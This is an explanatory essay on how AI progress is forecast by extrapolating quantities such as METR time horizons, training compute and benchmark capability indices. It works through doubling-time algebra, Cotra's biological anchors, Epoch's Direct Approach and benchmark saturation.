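# Choosing which quantity to extrapolate when forecasting AI progress

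## What a trend forecast is made of

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. Forecasts often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in one common definition means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sorts the quantitative methods into expert surveys, prediction markets, models built around computing power, and trend extrapolation.

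Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements of a quantity and extends it until it reaches a value that the forecaster takes to mark the event. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the AI should complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that the best AIs' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster can get a date by choosing a task length that seems long enough to matter and extending the trend until it reaches that length.

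### The five choices

Getting to a date takes five choices: a metric, a horizontal axis, a curve, a stretch of data and a threshold.

The metric is the measured quantity whose past values the forecaster extends into the future. Candidates include training compute (the total computation used to train a model), scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a capability index (a single scale that statistically combines many benchmarks), the time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work). A metric's name does not fully specify it. In a research note, METR (2026) found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of between five and seven doublings. A forecaster therefore needs to specify a set of tasks before extrapolating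 the time horizon.

Most forecasters put calendar time on the horizontal axis. The alternative is compute, or effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms so that better methods count as more compute. Data up to 2025 barely distinguish the two. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which makes the trend a straight line on either axis. The two axes give different forecasts when compute growth changes. In their model, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, so a shortage of chips or money delays every date on the calendar chart. The model rules out, by assumption, a runaway in which AI speeds up its own software research without extra hardware. Calendar time has the practical advantage that everyone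 knows the date, whereas companies often keep their compute figures private.

A trend forecast also needs a curve. The usual choice is an exponential, in which the quantity doubles at a constant interval, called the doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends this choice on the grounds that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much worse. METR also rejects the logistic, or S-shaped, curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and when only the left half of an S is available, small differences in the data can lead to almost any estimate of the eventual plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses METR's data but favors the S-shaped curve, which had by far the lowest error of the three versions of its model. But that error was measured on the same few data points used to fit the model, and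 the model assumes from the start that progress levels off unless another breakthrough arrives.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, leans instead towards superexponential growth, where the doubling time gets shorter. Its argument in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) is conceptual. It argues that AIs will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, which makes the horizon infinite, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time. Past data constrain the choice of curve only weakly, because S-curves and mildly superexponential growth both look exponential early on.

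The stretch of data a forecaster fits matters because the slope has changed. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Someone who fits only the latest year assumes that a trend break, meaning a lasting change in the metric's growth rate, has occurred. (The term also covers the point at which nobody can measure the metric any longer.) Short records make such breaks hard to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, but none on another test, which had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect much.

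The threshold is the value of the metric that stands for the event, and probably the choice with the least evidence behind it. One difficulty is deciding what the event is. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Even a precisely defined event may not correspond to a clear number. The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they do not know which time horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does.

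### From a doubling time to a date

Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* describes the common argument for short timelines as a slope combined with a remaining distance. For exponential growth the combination is one line of algebra. If a quantity now stands at some current value and doubles every D months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). Set the result equal to the threshold, solve for t, and the answer is:

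time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold / current value)

The logarithm is just the number of doublings still to go.

Suppose, for illustration only, that the best AI has a time horizon of 16 hours. A forecaster might defend a threshold of one work month (167 hours) or one work year (2,000 hours). The doubling time could be seven months, as in METR's original paper, or 3.6 months, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the most recent models.

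| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (work month) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours (work year) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

The answers range from one to four years. A forecaster who used the easy threshold and the slow trend would give almost the same date as one who used the hard threshold and the fast trend, but their agreement would mean very little because they differ on both the threshold and the trend.

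Sixteen hours was the longest horizon that METR's previous set of tasks could measure reliably, but Faisal reports that the newest models manage about a work week. Starting from 40 hours instead of 16 takes a little under five months off each answer in the fast column and about nine months off each answer in the slow column.

In this formula, an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, while an error in the threshold or the current value only adds or removes some doublings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or roughly four months on the fast trend and eight on the slow one.

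The simple formula does not apply to superexponential growth. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the trend would reach the work-year threshold after about 36 months instead of 49. It would pass every finite threshold within 70 months, so setting a higher threshold could not move the forecast date beyond that.

Statisticians call this kind of freedom "forking paths", meaning the many defensible choices an analyst could have made, each of which could have given a different result from the same data. The table varies only two of the five choices, with two values for each.

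The same algebra works for quantities other than time horizons. Lifland and colleagues apply it to coding uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speed-up. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x for Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a later milestone than Automated Coder, would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

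### What forecasters ask of a metric

An ideal metric for this procedure would have a long record, because a slope fitted to only a few points is unreliable. It would have no ceiling below the threshold. It would resist gaming, since a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it (Goodhart's law). It would have a causal link to the outcome, so that the outcome could not easily stall while the metric kept rising. Forecasters would also know what value of the metric corresponds to reaching the outcome.

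No metric now in use has all five properties. Which ones a metric lacks depends a good deal on whether it measures the inputs to AI systems, their performance on tests, or their effects once people use them.

Training compute is an input, and developers get better models partly by using more of it. It has the longest record of the group, and Sarma and colleagues put its growth at roughly four to six times a year since 2010. It has no threshold of its own, so some forecasters take one from estimates of the human brain's computing power. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and at past growth rates each factor of ten moves the forecast date by well over a year. Sarma and colleagues also call input thresholds crude because the same amount of compute can produce systems of quite different ability.

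Benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons are test results. They are closer to what people care about. A single benchmark is the clearest example of a metric with a ceiling. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, while human experts score around 90%. Leading models score so near the top that the test no longer distinguishes them, which is called saturation. A curve fitted to such scores flattens even if AI progress doesn't slow.

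A capability index avoids the ceiling on a single benchmark's scores by adding harder benchmarks as models near the top of old ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this makes the scale harder to interpret. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) projects a capability score of about 4.4 by October 2028. Because that score is hard to interpret on its own, the paper converts it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The converted forecast therefore depends on the time horizon's uncertain threshold.

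The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, because a longer task is always possible, but someone has to build the longer tasks and measure how long people take to complete them. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite, METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That range spans nearly four doublings, slightly more than the gap between a work month and a work year. METR has since added longer tasks, though the full title of its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

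The time horizon can also be gamed. *How to game the METR plot* observes that METR's 2025 results relied on very few tasks in some important length ranges, that many of these were cybersecurity contests, and that descriptions of the tasks were public. A company could have raised its score by training on such contests, though the essay does not show that any company did.

Performance on any test also differs from performance on the job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from a capability index, at 80% success, with the horizons OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. The estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. A constant gap of that size would make a forecast of time horizons about five doublings too high. Naam believes the data show the gap widening, which would make the slope wrong too.

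Revenue and uplift are effects of AI progress. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, and it is hard to inflate by training a model on test questions. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated revenue from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1 times annually, and found that it would reach $100 trillion, around the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The group gives this some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, that revenue trends change all the time, and that nobody knows what level of revenue would count as AGI.

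Uncertainty about the threshold matters less for uplift. Lifland and colleagues are unsure whether to set the threshold for Automated Coder at 20x or 32x, but at a five-month doubling time the difference moves the forecast by less than four months. However, uplift lacks a reliable record of past values. Their estimate of its growth relies on surveys in which Anthropic's employees put their own coding speed-up at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x, and they suspect the employees overestimated. Outsiders can do little to check these figures. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

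## The case for extrapolating compute

Training compute is convenient to extrapolate because forecasters can count it across decades in a single unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one step of arithmetic, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit.

The second part of the argument is that compute limits what developers can build. Epoch AI argued in 2022 that many neural-network designs that succeeded in the 2010s had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers had the computing power to train them. It added that compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while a well-known measure of algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Researchers had also found scaling laws, fitted curves showing how a model's prediction error falls as developers add compute. Finally, forecasters can look up the causes of compute growth in advance,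 such as budgets, chip prices and data-center construction.

### The record since 2012

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made the trend famous. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law's two-year doubling time would have given sevenfold growth. Within two months, Carey warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that developers would soon be unable to pay for growth at that pace.

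The trend broke almost immediately. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that compute in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's curve implied about ten doublings. Extending the curve over those three years would have overestimated compute by a factor of more than 500.

Longer records show slower growth in compute. The 2018 forecast used a doubling time of 3.4 months, or 11.5x a year, while Epoch AI puts growth since 2010 at 4.4x a year. Epoch AI's latest figure, in *Trends in AI* (2026), is 5x a year for leading language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. So the 2018 forecast extrapolated a good quantity but still went wrong because of an unlucky choice of years.

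### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose wide use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based the compute threshold for such a model on the human brain.

The first step was to estimate how much compute such a model would need with the algorithms of 2020. The main version starts from the brain's processing speed and adds a factor of ten because artificial designs seemed cruder. The result is about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. The ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks then suggests about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), slightly fewer than the brain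 has synapses. A scaling law turns the parameter count into a quantity of training data, and the pieces multiply together:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

Here F is FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants from the scaling law. H is the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long a model has to run before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is different from METR's time horizon. H may be a single word for writing grammatical English, or years for abilities that evolution shaped over whole generations. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on its value, the median requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

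Cotra combined three versions of this calculation with three other ways of reading "the compute that trained the brain". Epoch AI lists the medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it takes as the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale network, H up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
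| Genome | Brain-speed model with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale network, H up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale network, H up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight went to the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

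The second step was to project what developers could afford. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these rates imply that effective compute would grow roughly 2.5x a year after 2025.

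The third step was to estimate, for each year, the probability that affordable effective compute had passed the requirement. The probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

The medium-horizon anchor illustrates how the date is calculated. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. If training compute grows 2.5x a year, it will reach the anchor in 29 years, around 2049.

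*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the assumptions with later measurements. It judges Cotra close on spending and on the price of compute, and badly wrong on algorithms, whose efficiency grew by 200% a year where she had expected 30%. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7x a year. At that rate the same gap closes in 11 years, around 2031. (The essay puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6x a year, somewhat above what her post-2025 assumptions imply. That would give about 2041.)

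Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study that found the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model nobody had built yet. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task's difficulty, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

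The essay now seems to have judged Cotra's spending forecast too favorably. She assumed that spending growth would slow to about 1.4x a year starting in 2025, but Epoch's November figures show training costs rising 3.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that total compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Those totals cover more than training runs, but they show no sign of the slowdown she assumed.

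Other compute models have also moved to earlier dates when updated. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which kept the brain-based threshold and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model first gave 2040 for AGI and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Correcting the inputs brings these models into line with other current forecasts, which is encouraging, but agreement among forecasts is weaker evidence than the arrival of AGI itself, which hasn't happened.

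### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to get a threshold without the brain. Its Direct Approach supposes that if a model can write scientific papers that experts can't tell from real ones, it can probably do scientific work, and that automating such work would transform the economy. A scaling law then gives the compute required:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, because human writing is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. As N and D grow, L falls towards E, and a judge needs to read more of the model's output to be sure that a machine wrote it. The forecaster chooses how much text a judge should have to read before being sure, and works back to the compute required.

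Epoch's 80% interval for that length ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words); a typical paper is about 5,600. Epoch then lowered the requirement because human judges are worse than an ideal statistical detector, with a median estimate that they need 53 times as much text. Both numbers came from polls of Epoch's own staff, and Epoch described the second as perhaps the most subjective in the model. So the threshold has a better theoretical basis than a brain comparison, but it still depends on guesses.

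Epoch treated the result as a soft upper bound, since someone might find a method that needs less compute than imitating human text, and lowered its estimates to allow for this. With projections of spending, hardware and algorithms added, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median was 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084.

Epoch's inputs have held up better than Cotra's, partly because Epoch revised them. In October 2023 it raised its range for yearly growth in training spending from 34–91% to 146–246%. It now measures growth of 250% (3.5x) a year, which is about the top of the revised range and far above the original one. For algorithms, Epoch started from 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5x, based on image-recognition models, compared with 3x in the later retrospective. Three years of good data on these inputs don't test whether the threshold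 is right.

### Objections and replies

Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 13 factors of ten apart, but as her defenders point out, the extremes roughly cancel. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. Fast growth also reduces the effect of errors in the threshold. An error of a factor of ten shifts the forecast by two and a half years when growth is 2.5x a year, and by slightly less than one year when it is 10.7x.

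*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* offers a different defense, that the method was only meant to limit the range of plausible dates. Training one giant model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route, so the year it becomes affordable is a rough latest date for transformative AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had argued that some new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds that most of his critique concerns assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how transformative AI will be built.

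Even so, many forecasters don't believe that affordable compute is enough. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put forecasting tournament participants' estimates into Cotra's model. The resulting dates were earlier than those the participants gave when asked directly. The AI Futures Project still extrapolates effective compute but no longer uses the brain to estimate how much is required. It bases that estimate on an extrapolation of METR's time horizon, so that metric's weaknesses carry over into the compute forecast.

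Developers have also changed how they use compute. Most of it used to go to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Much more now goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is scored on the results, and to inference, or running the model, often through long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI found that growth in its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Yet Epoch still describes training compute as growing at a single rate of 5x a year since 2020, so someone tracking only that rate would have missed the acceleration.

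The usual reply is that effective compute already includes gains from better training methods. I think this reply has a drawback that is easy to overlook.

Analysts can't measure effective compute directly, so they infer it from test results, and their estimates depend heavily on the test. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by about 3.5x a year, but their 95% interval runs from roughly 2x to 37x. Analysts also attribute any gain that raw compute doesn't explain to algorithmic progress, so almost no result could contradict the framework. Compute is attractive to extrapolate because it has a physical unit, but only raw compute has one, and both Cotra's forecast and Epoch's rely on effective compute.

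Companies have also stopped publishing their training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that its data on the training of closed models after early 2025 are limited. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for a model xAI released in 2025.

Outsiders can work around some of this secrecy because data centers are hard to hide. OpenAI disclosed that its data-center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9 over the next two years. Epoch AI converts this into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending is broadly similar. For Google DeepMind, Epoch can only narrow the figure to between about 1 million and 2.5 million. On a trend of 5x a year, an error of that size moves a forecast date by about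 seven months, which is tolerable. The bigger problem is that these totals cover whole companies, so outsiders can't tell from them how much compute went into training any one model.

Chip counts are imperfect too, because an H100-equivalent reflects a chip's peak speed on paper, while real performance also depends on memory, networking and software. Newer designs differ more from one another in these respects. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw compute grew 2.6x. Because that gap is widening, raw chip counts misstate the trend's growth rate as well as its level. This comparison is about running models, so it may matter less for pre-training than for reinforcement learning, in which models generate many attempts.

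### What happens if compute slows down

Forecasters who extrapolate compute can anticipate some breaks in the trend, which is probably the best argument for their approach. Part of the evidence is that each step up in scale takes longer to arrange. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent chips worth less than $30 million almost at once, that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and that a new cutting-edge chip factory, at around $300 billion, takes four to five.

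The other part is the size of the market. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that they can't grow much faster than total supply, and continuing to quadruple each year would mean more than doubling an industry budget of perhaps $1 trillion annually. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Projections of this kind have had some success. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch had projected.

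Whitfill and colleagues work out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. The second describes how algorithms improve. More compute for experiments, E, produces more ideas (λ), while ideas may get harder to find as algorithms get better (β). When E grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, then:

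growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Since the horizon and training compute have both grown steadily, s must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The paper estimates s at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

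The second equation contains no researchers, human or AI, so the model rules out a runaway in AI software research, often called a software-only singularity. This assumes that experiments are the bottleneck and that additional AI researchers therefore add nothing. The paper says that the assumption is contestable and that the model would stop applying once such a runaway began. In a variant that includes human staff, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that variant uses the growth of OpenAI's human workforce, so it doesn't settle the dispute about AI labor.

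To test whether s is constant, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the horizon, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. The paper does not treat the evidence as decisive, because it covers only two families and many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

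The forecast takes OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend predicts. Harder milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens while compute is still growing fast. If returns to compute are diminishing, as results from the largest models hinted, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

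Progress since November 2025 fits poorly with the strict proportionality. The time horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to about 3.6 in Faisal's estimate for the most recent models. For compute alone to explain that, OpenAI's compute growth would have had to rise from about 4x a year to about 15x, but Epoch's figures for 2026 point to another year of roughly 4x. The extra speed must have come from something else, perhaps reinforcement learning or AI's help with research, which the model leaves out. A compute slowdown could still delay the later milestones. But the seven-year figure starts from the slower trend, and by the paper's reasoning, any milestone that AIs reach before compute growth slows will hardly be delayed.

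## The case for extrapolating benchmark scores, alone or combined

Benchmarks measure a model's performance, whereas compute is an input. A better training method therefore raises scores straight away, while a forecaster who tracks compute has to infer the improvement afterwards. Writing a benchmark's questions and answer key takes work, but running another model on them costs little, and developers publish scores with almost every release. A score can also have a natural threshold, such as the pass mark of a professional exam.

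### What a ceiling does to a curve

Scores can't go above 100%, and they usually approach it along an S-shaped curve. The standard description is the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is a model's ability minus the test's difficulty. Suppose ability starts equal to difficulty and rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Straight line through the first two scores |
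|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 119% |

The line is too high by year 2 and impossible by year 3. Someone who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that progress was slowing, because the yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 15 to 7 even though ability grows at a constant rate. The bottom of the curve is misleading too. On a test that is far too hard, the same steady growth produces scores of 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, which look like a long stall followed by a breakthrough.

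Converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), undoes the logistic function and recovers the straight line 0, 1, 2, 3, but it also magnifies errors in scores near 100%. On a test of 200 questions, sampling error alone is 0.14 units of ability at a score of 50%, 0.32 units at 95% and 0.71 units at 99%. One unit is a year of progress in this example, so at 99% a forecaster can hardly distinguish this year's model from next year's.

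The conversion also assumes that the highest achievable score is 100%. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and the formula will put its ability at about 3 even if the model keeps improving.

### How fast benchmarks saturate

Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied the problem across 60 text benchmarks. They drew candidates from highly cited papers and from 61 reports that large developers had published with their models, then kept those with clear scoring and current leaderboards. For each benchmark they compared the best score with the fifth best:

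R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is near 1 when the five leading models' scores are too close to tell apart. It was at least 0.7, which the study classes as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

The "nearly half" figure is less firm than it sounds because it depends on how the study measures saturation. To stop a few enormous tests from dominating, the study treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a 10,000-question test where the leaders score about 90%, a gap of up to 2.5 points between them then counts as high saturation, although 2.5 points is about six standard errors by the ordinary formula. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the ordinary formula, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The measure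 also counts clustering at any score level, so a benchmark on which five models tie at 60% can count as highly saturated even though scores could still rise by 40 points.

The evidence on what causes saturation is mixed. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the study analyzed all the factors together. The other was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation score is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the score.

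Benchmark saturation is often blamed on contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. Keeping the questions secret should prevent this. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison was unlikely to detect one. They have stronger evidence that question format makes little difference, since the 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as the 28 with multiple-choice or similar formats. They suspect that developers improve their models against any fixed target until the differences disappear, whether or not questions leak.

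Documented problems such as contamination, wrong answers or ambiguous wording were also common, affecting 40 of the benchmarks. Those 40 were more saturated, but they were also 20 months older on average, and people have had longer to find faults in older tests.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, is a recent example. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a cleaned-up replacement for an earlier test. Akhtar and colleagues report OpenAI's later finding that many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training. Broken checks lower scores and familiar code raises them, but a forecaster can't assume that their effects on the trend cancel out.

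MMLU also has a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with up to ten answer options instead of four, and METR has had to add longer tasks to its own suite. Quality control is still uneven. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that of eight benchmarks it had tried to review, it verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to grade the other four.

Each replacement leaves the forecaster with two short curves in different units. A record of several years therefore requires some way of joining them.

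### How a combined index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. Its equation is the logistic curve again:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model should score 50% when the two are equal. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, because scores then rise gradually over a wide range of capability.

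The method works because some models have taken more than one test. For example, if two tests each have a slope of 1 and model A scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second, A is one unit above the first test and one unit below the second. The tests are therefore two units apart. If model B has taken only the second test and scored 73%, it is one unit above that test and two units above A. It would probably score about 95% on the first test.

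The paper does the same with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It leaves out models with three scores or fewer. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Many solutions fit equally well, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one.

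The calculation does not use release dates or training compute. This is a strength for forecasting because the method does not build in a trend over time, so when the best models' capability turns out to rise in a nearly straight line, that is a finding.

### From capability scores to a forecast

The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 stood at about 2.65 in 2025, and extending the line gives the forecast of about 4.4 by October 2028. To turn that into a time horizon, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes the models that METR had also measured, fits a line to a random 60% of them and checks it on the rest:

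time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks generally did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough shared models. SWE-bench Verified gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. Any two quantities that both rise over time will correlate strongly, so these percentages somewhat overstate how well the mapping works. The comparison between the index and single benchmarks is more informative, since the shared upward trend inflates all of their scores.

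The resulting 17-week forecast is easy to misread because it uses calendar weeks, not work weeks. The formula gives about 180 for GPT-5, which makes sense only in minutes. For a score of 4.4, it gives about 115,000 minutes, or 1,900 hours. Seventeen weeks is close to that only if a week has 168 hours, which makes the forecast about 2,900 hours. The remaining gap is probably rounding, because raising the capability score by 0.1 multiplies the horizon by 1.45. Assuming 40-hour work weeks would give 680 hours, two doublings fewer. The central forecast is therefore longer than a work year, and the 95% interval runs from about 440 to 5,000 hours.

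That interval understates the uncertainty. METR had measured horizons of only a few hours when the paper appeared, so the forecast extends the mapping nine or ten doublings beyond its data. The paper calls the forecast naive because the forecast doesn't account for what drives the trend.

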